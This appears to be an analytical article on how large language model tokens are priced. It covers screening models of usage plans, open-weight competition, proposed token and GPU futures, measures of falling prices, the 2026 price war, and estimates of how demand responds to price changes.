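The model starts with a customer that has many tasks. Let wᵢ be the importance of task i and xᵢ the tokens the customer spends on it. More tokens give a better result, but each adds less than the one before. In a simple case, the task is worth wᵢ × √xᵢ. A customer with a budget of X tokens does best when one more token would add the same value on every task, which means dividing the budget in proportion to wᵢ². With that division, the total value is

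value = θ × √X, where θ = √(w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + …)

So θ is all the seller needs to know about the customer. A firm with one task of importance 5 has θ = 5, as does a firm with two tasks of importance 3 and 4, or one with 25 tasks of importance 1. If each has 25 units of tokens, the first uses them all on its one task, the second uses 9 on the task of importance 3 and 16 on the task of importance 4, and the third uses one on each task. All three get a value of 25 and would choose the same plan. The general model replaces the square root with another exponent between 0 and 1, allows for several classes of tokens, and includes fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a customer's own data.

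The seller still doesn't know any particular customer's θ, only how θ is distributed among customers. If it did know, it could charge each customer the full value of the service. Instead it has to offer a menu and let customers choose, which economists call screening. The danger is that a heavy user picks a plan meant for a lighter one, so the seller makes the small plans smaller than they should be. An efficient plan would add quality until the cost of a little more equalled θ. The most profitable plan stops where that cost equals

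θ − (1 − F(θ)) / f(θ)

Here F(θ) is the share of customers with an index below θ, and f(θ) is the density of customers at θ. The term after the minus sign is large when many customers have an index above θ, because a more generous plan at θ would force the seller to cut prices for all of them.

Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, the first version of the paper, work through an example in which θ runs from 0 to 1 and small customers are more common than large ones. With one unit of money set at $1,200, four of the plans on the best menu are:

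| Customer's θ | Token budget, at the seller's cost | Price of the plan | Price per dollar of budget | Value to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $12 | $88 | $7.33 | $96 |
| 0.5 | $75 | $250 | $3.33 | $300 |
| 0.67 | $300 | $600 | $2.00 | $800 |
| 1 | $7,050 | $7,900 | $1.12 | $9,600 |

Customers with an index below one-third buy nothing. The customer at 0.67 gains $200 from its own plan, but would gain only $150 from the $250 plan, which is worth $400 to it. The seller deliberately makes the small plans smaller than is efficient. Giving the customer at 0.5 a budget of $300 instead of $75 would cost the seller $225 and add $300 of value. But if the seller priced the enlarged plan to leave this customer as well off as before, the customer at 0.67 would want it too.

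These plans are committed-spend contracts. The customer pays a fixed price for a budget and spends it on any class of token at the seller's marginal cost, the cost of processing one more token. The seller's profit comes from the price of the plan. Since relative token prices match relative costs, the customer has no reason to choose a needlessly expensive mix, such as long outputs where more context in the prompt would do. The same plan can also be written as a minimum spend with a discount. For example, $600 spent at twice marginal cost buys as much as a $300 budget at marginal cost. The first version of the paper used an upfront fee plus marked-up tokens. The customer at 0.5 would pay $100 upfront and $150 for tokens at twice their cost, again a total of $250.

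The result depends on the strong assumptions that there is one seller, that its cost per token is constant, and that returns to extra tokens diminish in the same way on every task. The last is doubtful when one task is a short email and another is a program that an agent works on for hours. If returns diminish at different rates, a single index no longer describes the customer. To show that no more complicated contract would earn more, *The Economics of Large Language Models*, a set of slides by Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, also assumes that a customer's θ reveals nothing about which of its tasks matter most. In the example, a seller that could set separate terms for each task would earn around 10% more, so it gives up fairly little by letting customers divide their budgets as they like.

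The customers in the model also know how many tokens they need, but real firms often don't, so a committed-spend contract is partly a bet on their future use. In a theory that included this uncertainty, the best contracts might require smaller commitments or let customers carry over unused budget.

### An open-weight competitor

The slides add a group of competitors that sell an open-weight model at marginal cost. The open model is cheaper to run but, in the case that Bergemann and colleagues solve, gains nothing from fine-tuning. Customers may use both models, but only one for each task. The customers fall into up to three groups, including those with a low θ, who use only the open model, and those with a high θ, who buy only from the leading seller and get as many tokens as they would without the competition.

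In Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* (2026), Smolin says that the leading AI seller should lower prices for mid-range users. These users could buy a small token budget from the leader and top it up with cheap open-model tokens. The leader prevents this by selling them a budget just large enough that topping up isn't worthwhile.

On OpenRouter, open-weight models handle most of the tokens, but most of the spending goes to closed models. This fits the prediction that low-value work moves to open models. In the theory, each customer uses one or the other, but firms often use both. Oman Observer reports that the software company Revenium, for instance, advises clients to let engineers use expensive models up to a limit and cheaper open ones after that.

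### How real price lists compare

Quantity discounts in subscriptions fit the theory well. Cursor's Ultra plan costs ten times as much as Pro and offers 20 times the usage. Smolin adds the example of Claude subscriptions, where Anthropic gives all paying users the same family of models and charges by the size of the usage budget. Copilot fits less well because its $19 and $39 seats both give one dollar of credit per dollar spent, whereas the theory predicts a better rate on the larger plan. GitHub did offer a better rate on the larger plan for the first three months, with $30 of credits on the $19 seat and $70 on the $39 seat.

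API price lists have no quantity discounts. Smolin reads this as a decision to put growth before profit, because a flat price per token at marginal cost creates the most total value. But a flat price can still be above marginal cost, and nobody outside the companies knows what that cost is. The uniform five-to-one ratio of output to input prices also doesn't look like pricing at cost. Some customers buy through private contracts instead, which Bergemann and colleagues expected to include discounts for scale, and Addepto's figures suggest that they do. Large customers may therefore already be on something close to the committed-spend menu, while small ones pay list price.

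### Token futures

A contract with a supplier protects a firm from price rises only until it expires. A futures contract, an agreement to trade something at a fixed price on a later date, could protect the firm without involving the supplier. Suppose a firm expects to use 100 billion tokens next June and buys futures for that amount at $2 per million. If the price rises to $3, its token bill rises from $200,000 to $300,000, but it makes $100,000 on the futures.

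Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, proposes such a contract for one million "Standard Inference Tokens". A standard token is one from a model that scores at least 86%, 67% and 92% on three well-known tests of general knowledge, programming and school mathematics, roughly the level of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo in January 2024. Nobody can store tokens and deliver them later, so buyers and sellers would settle in cash against an index. The index would average providers' prices, weighted by volume, with no provider counting for more than 30%. It would adjust each price for the model's ability:

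adjusted price = list price × (standard score / model's score)

Xing compares the test scores to the limits on density and sulphur in contracts for crude oil, which also varies in quality. But the adjustment is far too small to account for the differences between models. It would reduce the price of a model with a perfect score by 14% on a test where the standard is 86%, while the most expensive models now cost 80 times as much as the cheapest. The thresholds would exclude almost no current models. Raising them would help only until the next generation of models, and a contract whose definition kept changing would be hard to trade.

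Tokens, like models, are not standardized. If a company switched to a tokenizer that splits text into smaller pieces and cut its price per token to match, a token price index would fall without customers saving anything. The index would also need a fixed mix of input, cached and output tokens, and no single mix suits both a chatbot and a coding agent.

These differences limit how well the contract would protect a buyer. By Xing's formula, futures can remove a share of price risk (measured as variance) equal to the square of the correlation between the buyer's own price and the futures price. That share is 72% at a correlation of 0.85, but only 9% at 0.3, which is plausible for a firm that buys one closed model whose maker changes the price once or twice a year. In Xing's simulations, futures reduce the volatility of costs by 62 to 78%, but the simulations use assumed price movements, so they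 are little evidence of how closely any firm's own price would follow the index. Futures on prices also don't protect buyers from uncertainty about how many tokens a task takes, which for agents is often larger than the uncertainty about price. Xing accepts that one condition for a successful market is not yet fully met, because token prices have mostly fallen and buyers who expect lower prices have little reason to lock in today's.

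Exchanges have started with futures on chip rentals rather than tokens. *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026) reports that CME Group, which runs some of the largest US futures markets, has announced contracts on the rental prices of two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the B200. Each contract covers one month's rental of a chip, according to 金融界's *芝商所(CME.US)计划于10月5日推出算力期货 开辟对冲AI风险新途径* (2026), and follows an index from the data company Silicon Data. An hour on an H100 is much easier to define than a standard token. But chip futures would mainly help companies that rent chips. A firm that buys tokens would be protected only as far as its supplier's prices follow chip rents, and better software can cut the cost of a token while rents stay the same.

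CME missed its October launch date because it lacked approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* (Campbell) had reported that it would miss the date. CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, had already complained that CME faced a long review while Kalshi, an exchange best known for prediction markets, was offering a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). On 20 October, the Hyperliquid Policy Center, an advocacy group, urged the CFTC to allow contracts on token prices as well as chip rents (EconoTimes, 2026, *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures*). By the end of that month, the CFTC had received more than 100 responses to its request for views on such contracts (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute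 derivatives as AI economy expands*).

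## How token prices have changed

Whether tokens became cheaper in 2026 depends on which price you follow. List prices of the newest models rose. OpenAI's flagship cost $2.50 per million input tokens before late April and costs $8 now. Quality-adjusted prices, which hold a model's ability fixed, have been falling about 13-fold a year, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article for the research group Epoch AI. Effective prices, meaning total spending divided by total tokens, fell from $1.15 per million in March to $0.68 in September among the American firms covered by *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, a newsletter from the corporate card company Ramp.

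### List prices of the newest models

OpenAI's list prices for its leading models in 2026, in dollars per million tokens, were:

| Model | Date of the price | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Before late April | 2.50 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 | Late April | 5 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Early September | 4 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 10 | 50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 8 | 40 |

A price series like this depends on which model counts as the successor to which. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). OpenAI now also sells GPT-6.2 Sol, at $2 and $10. The price has doubled if GPT-6.2 Astra is the successor to the September Sol, but halved if GPT-6.2 Sol is.

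Statisticians can track prices with a matched-model index, which follows each model's own price from month to month. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses this method for software in the consumer price index. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built such an index from current and archived price pages covering 3,208 models and found that prices fell only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026.

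The index barely moves because sellers seldom change the prices of closed models. Demirer and colleagues found that on OpenRouter, weighted by use, the price of a closed model changed in 0.9% of weeks and that of an open-weight model in 10.5%. A closed model usually keeps its launch price for as long as it is sold, and its maker offers better value by releasing a better model at a similar price. A matched-model index misses that improvement because a new model has no earlier price to compare with.

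Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted 62 list prices from 2020 to 2026 into tiers and found that economy models halved in price every 1.1 years, while flagships showed almost no trend. Some of this contrast comes from the method, because Du sorted the models partly by price, and a flagship that became cheap enough would leave the flagship tier. Economy prices also varied widely around their trend, and time explains only about a fifth of the variation.

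### The price war of 2026

After prices doubled with GPT-5.5, the next big change was a cut. On 30 July, OpenAI lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model of that generation, by 80%, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). It also cut the price of the mid-sized Terra by 20%, to $2 and $12, and left Sol's price unchanged. Subscribers paid the same monthly fee, but work done with Luna or Terra used less of their allowance.

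Luna's input price had matched that of Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheapest model, but fell to a fifth of it. It was also below that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, according to Willison (2026), in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*. Willison had been running a demonstration site on the Google model and moved it to Luna immediately. A small application can switch this easily, but a bank that has to test and approve each model will take longer.

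Two weeks later, Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported that rising bills were pushing companies to use less AI and look for cheaper models, and that the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek were winning customers in Silicon Valley and Europe. Anthropic was advertising its new Claude Opus 5 as half the price of Fable 5, its most capable model. On a chart from Artificial Analysis that Willison described, DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost about 3 cents per benchmark task. Models with similar or lower scores cost ten times as much, and those with higher scores cost between 40 cents and $3.

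The cheapest models have since become far cheaper, while the top models have come down by a fifth:

| Maker's model | Earlier price in 2026, input / output | Successor in December | Change in input price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cheapest (GPT-5.6 Luna, before the July cut) | $1 / $6 | GPT-6 Luna, $0.10 / $0.50 | −90% |
| Anthropic's cheapest (Claude Haiku 4.5) | $1 / $5 | Claude Haiku 5.5, $0.10 / $0.50 | −90% |
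| OpenAI's most capable (GPT-6 Astra) | $10 / $50 | GPT-6.2 Astra, $8 / $40 | −20% |
| Anthropic's most capable (Claude Fable 5.1) | $10 / $50 | Claude Fable 5.2, $8 / $40 | −20% |

This is roughly what one would expect if open-weight models compete mainly for simple work. Haiku's price fell less for long prompts, though. Haiku 5.5 has a surcharge on prompts above 100,000 tokens, so a document that long costs half of what it did on Haiku 4.5, rather than a tenth.

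### The price of a fixed level of ability

If a firm wants its invoices read correctly and doesn't care which model reads them, the price that matters is the price of a given level of ability. Demirer and colleagues tracked this using OpenRouter prices from July 2023 onward, which they collected from its website and the Internet Archive. They also used Microsoft Azure records of each firm's daily token use, up to June 2025, to check patterns of use among more established companies. They measured ability with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines eight benchmarks, then grouped models by score and tracked the lowest input price in each group. For models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, that price fell about 1,000-fold in two years, or roughly 32-fold a year.

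Demirer and colleagues also compared models on sale at the same time. Open-weight models cost 87 to 90% less than closed models with the same score on the ability index, yet they handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens at the time. Many customers may have been overpaying, but the researchers suggest that the index may miss some differences in ability, and that buyers may also care about brand, privacy and customer support. The same doubt applies to comparisons over time, because a cheap new model that matches GPT-4's score may not match GPT-4 at everything a firm used it for.

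The measured fall in prices varies widely with the test used. In 2025, Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work by Erol and colleagues in which the expected cost of getting a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another.

Epoch's newer estimate averages over five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score over time. They measured cost per question rather than per token, so the estimate includes savings from models that need fewer tokens. At the end of January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.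 On average, the cost of a given score fell 47% a quarter, which compounds to 13-fold a year (0.53⁴ ≈ 1/13). It fell 7- to 10-fold a year on the games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics.

The rate of decline also depends on how long ago a model first reached the score. Costs fall 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge extra for an ability nobody else sells. A study that tracks recently reached scores will therefore find faster declines than one that tracks an old score, even with the same data.

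### Why another index falls by only 40% a year

Zhu reached a much lower figure with a method that statisticians already use for computers, a hedonic index. It fits the equation

log(price) = constant + β × ability + month effect

to all the models on sale, and the month effects trace how the price of a given ability changes. Zhu estimated ability from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the index fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10 to 59%. A 13-fold fall is 92%.

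Average list prices in Zhu's data rose by about 7% a year. The whole decline in the index came from better models arriving at similar prices, and it happened in steps. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when the data first included DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and the small versions of GPT-5. The index did not fall between January and July 2026. Zhu's main window stops there, so it excludes most of the price war.

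Part of the gap between 40% and 92% comes from how much each model counts. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that is capable enough, whereas Zhu's index gives an expensive model that few people buy the same weight as a cheap, popular one. Tracking the cheapest model can overstate the fall in prices as more models are released, because the lowest price in a long list tends to be lower than the lowest in a short one. In Zhu's data, the number of models above one fixed level of ability rose from 14 to 268, which would have pushed the lowest price down even if typical prices had not changed.

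But this can't be the main explanation. When Zhu also followed only the cheapest listing, the price fell by 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level of ability, still far less than 92%. The rest of the difference must come from the tests, the periods and the number of tokens each answer takes. Zhu could not determine the effect of token numbers because the data's token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu applied to all earlier months. With those counts, the quality-adjusted cost per task did not clearly fall. That is weak evidence against Epoch's estimate, since the data included only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch's lowest costs.

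If test questions leak into a model's training data, its score overstates its ability and it looks like better value than it is. Six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could check showed signs consistent with such leaks. In Zhu's most troubling result, leaving those six out cut the estimated fall in prices from 40% to 29% a year, with an interval that included zero. The ranking of models hardly changed (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.998), but the index also depends on how much better one model is than another, and leaked questions distort that. Epoch's estimate uses fewer benchmarks, so leaks are at least as much of a concern there.

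Accounting for sales could move the figure in the other direction. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, a similar index fell 86% over the year when Zhu weighted each listing equally and 95% when he weighted models by tokens. Customers seem to have bought more of the models that were becoming better value. The 40% figure is therefore probably too low for a buyer who shops around, and 92% is a reasonable guess for one who switches to the cheapest adequate model every few months. A firm that stays with one closed model sees almost no price decline.

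Cost per task gives a more direct comparison than list price. GPT-6 Astra's list price was 2.5 times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but Artificial Analysis found that Astra cost only about 60% more per task on general tests and 15% more on coding, because it used fewer tokens. In November, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task. GPT-6.2 Sol's list price is 20% of Astra's, so most of the saving comes from the lower price and the rest from fewer tokens or a bigger cache discount.

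Such comparisons are valid only within one round of testing. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 59 on the Intelligence Index in July, but in September the model scored 47. It is unlikely to have become that much worse in two months, so the tests must have become harder. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) also started including cached tokens in its cost figures, so figures from before and after that change are not comparable either.

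### What firms pay per token

Although the price of matching GPT-4's ability fell sharply, customers on OpenRouter paid about as much per token at the end of 2025 as at the start. Demirer and colleagues put the average input price near $1 per million tokens through the year, while the output price moved between about $2 and $4. Customers spent the savings on better models. The median token came from a model scoring 0.30 on the Intelligence Index in January and 0.44 by the end of the year. Prices also varied widely between jobs. Late in the year, customers paid $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation and $0.17 for translation.

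These averages leave out cache discounts, which OpenRouter did not yet report, so customers paid less than the averages suggest. The difference is large for agents. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) examined a firm whose programmers used Claude Opus through the coding agent Claude Code. Of 15.3 billion input tokens, 99.3% were cache reads. Caching cut the bill by 88.6% compared with paying the full input price for the same tokens. If a firm like this replaces chatbots with agents, its average price per token can fall by most of that percentage while its total bill rises, even if no seller changes a price.

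Ramp's fall from $1.15 to $0.68, which is 41%, could therefore have several causes. Suppose a firm buys only input tokens from a model with a list price of $4, that 80% of them are cache reads, and that those cost a tenth of the list price. Its effective price is 0.2 × $4 + 0.8 × $0.40 = $1.12. Three modest changes are enough to bring that down to Ramp's September figure:

| Change | Effective price per million tokens |
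|---|---|
| Starting point | $1.12 |
| The seller cuts its list price by 20% | $0.90 |
| Cache reads rise from 80% to 85% of tokens | $0.75 |
| A fifth of the tokens move to a model at half the price | $0.68 |

The numbers in this example are invented. Ramp does not publish a breakdown of the real fall, but there is evidence for two of the three causes. OpenAI and Anthropic both cut list prices in the weeks before September, which must have contributed to the fall, although the doubling of the list price with GPT-5.5 in April had the opposite effect. Firms also told Ramp that they were making cheaper models the default for their staff. The share of tokens used on frontier models, such as Opus, Fable and Sol, fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in September.

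That 45% was still higher than the share at the start of July. A shift away from frontier models can therefore help explain a fall in price after the August peak, but not one over the whole summer. Firms may instead have switched to cheaper frontier models, for instance from Fable 5 to Opus 5 at half the price, which Ramp's categories would not show. Caching has probably also increased as agents have spread, but Ramp gives no figure for it.

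Open-weight models explain little of the fall in token prices on Ramp. Only 6.4% of the businesses on Ramp that spend on AI pay for the services through which Ramp detects open-weight use. On OpenRouter, open-weight models' share of tokens rose from about a quarter in December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026. Switching to these models must have put much more downward pressure on average prices there, so an index built from OpenRouter data would be a poor guide to what Ramp's customers pay.

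### Whether prices cover costs

Today's prices may not last if sellers are losing money on every token. If the price doesn't cover the chips and electricity used to answer a request, the company loses more with every sale. A company whose prices cover those but not the training, research and staff behind the model can still become profitable by selling more.

Anthropic is the one large seller with recent accounts. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts its spending on compute and infrastructure that quarter at nearly $10 billion, without separating training from serving customers. Even if all of that spending went to serving customers, revenue exceeded it by about $7 billion, so customers almost certainly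 pay more on average than the computing cost of their requests. After all operating costs, Anthropic lost about 3% of revenue. It mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts for the loss, and it had made an operating profit the quarter before.

An average price can hide large subsidies. Heavy subscribers like the developer Danjou may cost Anthropic far more than they pay, while companies that pay full API prices make up the difference. Some API prices are also promotional, such as Google's half-price launch of Gemini 4 Carbon. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr argued that part of the price decline they measured reflects investors covering AI companies' losses, and that adding those losses back would flatten the price curve.

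Subsidies from investors would make the price of reaching a given score fall faster than the cost, but not by much. A subsidy can lower prices once, and perhaps again if it grows, but it can't divide them by 13 every year. If the cost had stayed the same and investors' money explained the entire fall in price, after two years customers would be paying 1/169 of the cost and investors the other 99.4%. Anthropic's accounts look nothing like that.

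Known technical changes also reduce costs. Many newer models use only part of their network for each token. DeepSeek-V3, in Du's example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, which cuts the computation about 18-fold. Chips have also become better suited to running AI models. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Many companies that sell access to open-weight models compete on price and did not pay to train the models, so their prices should be close to running costs. If they can sell models with the same measured ability for about a tenth of the price of closed models, the makers of closed models either have much higher running costs or earn a good margin on each token.

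The July cuts are harder to attribute to efficiency alone. OpenAI attributed them to lower operating costs and reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, working under human direction, had rewritten some of the software that runs the models. This helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20%, and other experiments made token generation over 15% more efficient. These savings could cover the 20% cut to Terra, but not the 80% cut to Luna. Either OpenAI had found much larger savings for Luna that it did not itemise, or it gave up a wide profit margin on Luna when cheaper rivals appeared, or it now sells Luna at a loss. A wide margin seems the most likely explanation, because Luna's input price had matched that of Anthropic's cheapest model until the cut, and DeepSeek was selling comparable ability for far less.

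## How businesses respond when token prices change

When OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July 2026, it needed customers to buy five times as many tokens to keep its revenue from the model unchanged. Across the industry, lower prices raise revenue only if the price elasticity of demand is greater than one in size. *Elastic Expectations*, a note from the trading firm Citadel Securities, argues that the AI revenues investors expect may depend on this elasticity.

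For price changes as large as this one, economists often assume that the elasticity is the same at every price. They can then calculate it from two prices and two quantities:

elasticity = ln(new quantity / old quantity) / ln(old price / new price)

With an elasticity of 0.5, an 80% price cut raises token use 2.2-fold and reduces spending by 55%. With an elasticity of 1.5, it raises token use 11-fold and more than doubles spending.

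Demirer and colleagues apply the same test to computing power. If competition keeps the price of a token equal to c, the cost of the computing needed to produce it, and customers buy D(c) tokens, then c × D(c) is both what customers spend and the value of the computing they use.

### One seller or the whole market

Suppose ten providers each sell 10 billion tokens a day of the same model. One cuts its price by 10% and gains 2 billion tokens a day, of which 1.8 billion come from the other nine providers and 0.2 billion are new work, so its elasticity is about 2. If all ten cut their prices by 10%, customers have no reason to switch providers. Each provider gains only the 0.2 billion tokens of new work, so the market's elasticity is about 0.2. Most studies measure something closer to the single provider's elasticity, because sellers change prices one at a time.

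*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that cheaper tokens can raise long-run use by making new kinds of work worth doing. Suppose an insurer has a million old claims, and checking each one for errors is worth 5 cents to it. If the price of a check falls from 20 cents to 8, the insurer still buys none, but at 4 cents it buys a million. It may need months to test the system first, so the increase may not appear in short-run data at all.

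### Sellers of the same model

Better models usually cost more and attract more customers, which hides the effect of price. Demirer and colleagues got around this by comparing providers that sell the same open-weight model on OpenRouter. They could not do the same for closed models, because different sellers of a closed model almost always charge the same price. Their data contain 32,539 observations, each covering one provider's sales of one model on one day. The regression has the form

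log(tokens) = β × log(price) + effects of speed, delay and maximum prompt length + fixed effects

Here β is the elasticity, with a minus sign. A fixed effect is a separate constant for each date, model or provider, which removes anything that stays the same within that group. The researchers added these in stages:

| What the fixed effects remove | Estimate of β | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between dates | −0.55 | 0.09 |
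| Differences between dates and between models | −1.08 | 0.19 |
| Each model's demand on each date, and each provider's usual sales of each model | −1.11 | 0.22 |

The first estimate still compares weak, cheap models with strong, expensive ones, so it understates the effect of price. The second compares providers of the same model, but a cheap provider might also be more reliable. The third accounts for this by measuring what happens when, for example, one provider changes its price for a DeepSeek model while other providers of it don't.

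An elasticity of 1.11 for one provider partly reflects customers switching from other providers of the same model. The elasticity of the whole market excludes this switching, so it should be smaller. Demirer and colleagues conclude that a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run, but they don't rule one out over several years.

The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is not strong. Even for a single provider, the 95% interval for the elasticity is roughly 0.7 to 1.5. OpenRouter's software also picks the provider for many requests, partly by price, so some of the measured response comes from an algorithm, which makes the market elasticity look even lower. But customers may not notice when one of 20 providers cuts its price for a few days, whereas many noticed OpenAI's cut to Luna, so these estimates may understate the response to large, public price changes. An elasticity near one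 is also surprisingly low for providers selling an identical product, where one might expect a small discount to win most of the business. Many customers apparently don't compare providers, or care more about speed and reliability.

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) also included closed models. Models rarely change price, so changes over time made up only 0.02% of the price variation in the data. Lisk therefore grouped each company's models into flagship, balanced and value products, whose average prices move as customers shift between the models within each product. Over 27 weeks to February 2026, the average elasticity of these products was 0.78 in absolute value.

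That figure depends on a guess about how many tokens customers could have bought elsewhere. Lisk assumed that OpenRouter handled half of the relevant market. The estimate rises to 1.10 if OpenRouter handled two-thirds, and to 1.21 if it handled 40%. At one-third, the model no longer produces a meaningful estimate. By one estimate, OpenRouter's share of global usage is about 2%.

An elasticity below one would also mean that sellers could increase their profits by raising prices. If a company raised its price by 10% and sold only 8% fewer tokens, its revenue would rise and its costs would fall. Lisk suggests that AI companies may forgo these profits to attract customers while the market is young. The estimate could also be too low.

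### Comparisons between different models and tasks

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest example of the pitfalls of comparing unlike products. It plots price against token use for the models on OpenRouter, and the trend line is almost flat. A model that cost 10% less was used only 0.5 to 0.7% more, which the researchers described as price-inelastic demand.

Two models in the same data show why that reading is doubtful. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 cost an average of $1.94 per million tokens, while Alibaba's small Qwen 2 7B cost about 5 cents. Sonnet was 37 times as expensive, yet it processed about 8,500 times as many tokens. Customers chose Sonnet because it was better, and raising the price of Qwen 2 7B would not have made it more popular.

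The size of this bias is easy to write down. If usage depends on both price and quality, and better models cost more, the slope of the trend line is

slope = −elasticity + (effect of quality on usage × rise in quality with price)

For the slope to be −0.06, the product in brackets would have to be 1.04 if the true elasticity is 1.1, or 2.94 if it is 3. Because the flat line is compatible with both, we can infer very little from it about what would happen if a seller changed its price. Aubakirova and colleagues didn't try to establish cause and effect. They also saw signs of a Jevons effect in the heavy use of cheap, fast models such as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but that use could have shifted from other models.

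In September 2025, Anthropic published a similar comparison between tasks, based on a million requests from its API customers. Tasks that cost 1% more per request were about 3% more common. Programming and mathematical tasks, for example, cost over 50% more than sales tasks but were far more common. After adjusting for the occupation and for how people work with Claude on each task, however, Anthropic found that a task that cost 1% more was 0.29% less common. On that estimate, a 10% cost reduction would raise use by about 3%.

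Costs in these data differ mainly because some tasks need longer prompts and answers. A firm that sends Claude a whole program to repair pays more than one that sends it a short sales email, and may be willing to because the repair is worth more. Some tasks are also more common in business than others. Anthropic noted that it was studying the relative use of different tasks, not how competitors' prices affect overall Claude use. The figure of 0.29 is therefore not an estimate of market elasticity, although people could easily mistake it for one.

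### OpenAI's discounts on OpenRouter

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol on 9 July 2026. From 27 July to 14 August, customers could buy Luna and Terra through OpenRouter at half price. The discount and OpenAI's list-price cuts of 30 July together lowered Luna's input price on OpenRouter from $1 to $0.10 per million tokens, and Terra's from $2.50 to $1.

OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily token use during the promotion with that of 8–26 July. The last two columns below follow from its figures and the full discounts:

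| Model | Discount from launch price | Change in daily tokens | Implied elasticity | Change in customers' spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 90% | 13.8-fold | 1.1 | 1.4-fold |
| Terra | 60% | 5.6-fold | 1.9 | 2.2-fold |
| Sol | None | 1.1-fold | – | 1.1-fold |

Customers spent more on both models after the discounts, as a Jevons effect requires. Relative to the size of the discount, they responded more strongly to Terra's, perhaps because it now cost what the weaker Luna had cost at launch.

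The elasticities are only approximate. For the first three days, the discount was 50% on both models. If customers used the same amount of Luna each day, they paid 16% of the launch price on average, which would put its elasticity at about 1.4. The models were also less than three weeks old when the promotion started, and new models usually gain users in their first weeks. But OpenAI launched Sol on the same day, and its usage grew only from 71.2 to 79.1 billion tokens a day, so the models' newness probably explains little of the increase. Removing Sol's growth from the other two leaves Luna's elasticity at about 1.1 and lowers Terra's to 1.8.

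Some customers may have changed where they bought their tokens without using more of them. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026) shows that Amazon matched OpenAI's new list prices, but those were still twice what OpenRouter was charging. A company that used Luna through Amazon could halve its bill by moving to OpenRouter, which would record all of the company's use as growth.

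Others switched models. Luna and Terra's share of all OpenRouter tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. Other companies' models lost 5.3 percentage points and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9, so OpenRouter attributes about three-quarters of the gain to share taken from competitors.

Shares can exaggerate switching, though, because they always add up to 100%. If every extra Luna and Terra token had been new work and the use of all other models had stayed the same, competitors' share would still have fallen from 92.9% to 86.3%, which is more than it actually did. Competitors' token use rose slightly during the promotion. But OpenRouter's traffic grew by an average of about 18% every 19 days over the past year, so competitors probably lost some growth to the discounted models. The promotion therefore probably caused both switching and new use, in unknown proportions. It can't show the elasticity of the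 whole market, because the prices of most tokens on OpenRouter didn't change.

More than 100,000 customers used Luna or Terra during the promotion. In the six days after it ended, 32% used either model again, and 18% used them at least as much as before. Total daily use of the two models was 38% higher than during the promotion, even though their prices on OpenRouter had doubled. OpenRouter said in a post on X that this was "mostly thanks to a few whales", meaning very large customers. Most customers had stopped using the models, at least for the moment, but a few had built something on them that needed far more tokens. A short promotion can therefore have a long-run effect that an elasticity calculated during the promotion doesn't capture. But six days and a handful of customers are too little evidence to estimate the size of that effect.

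### Loyalty and switching between models

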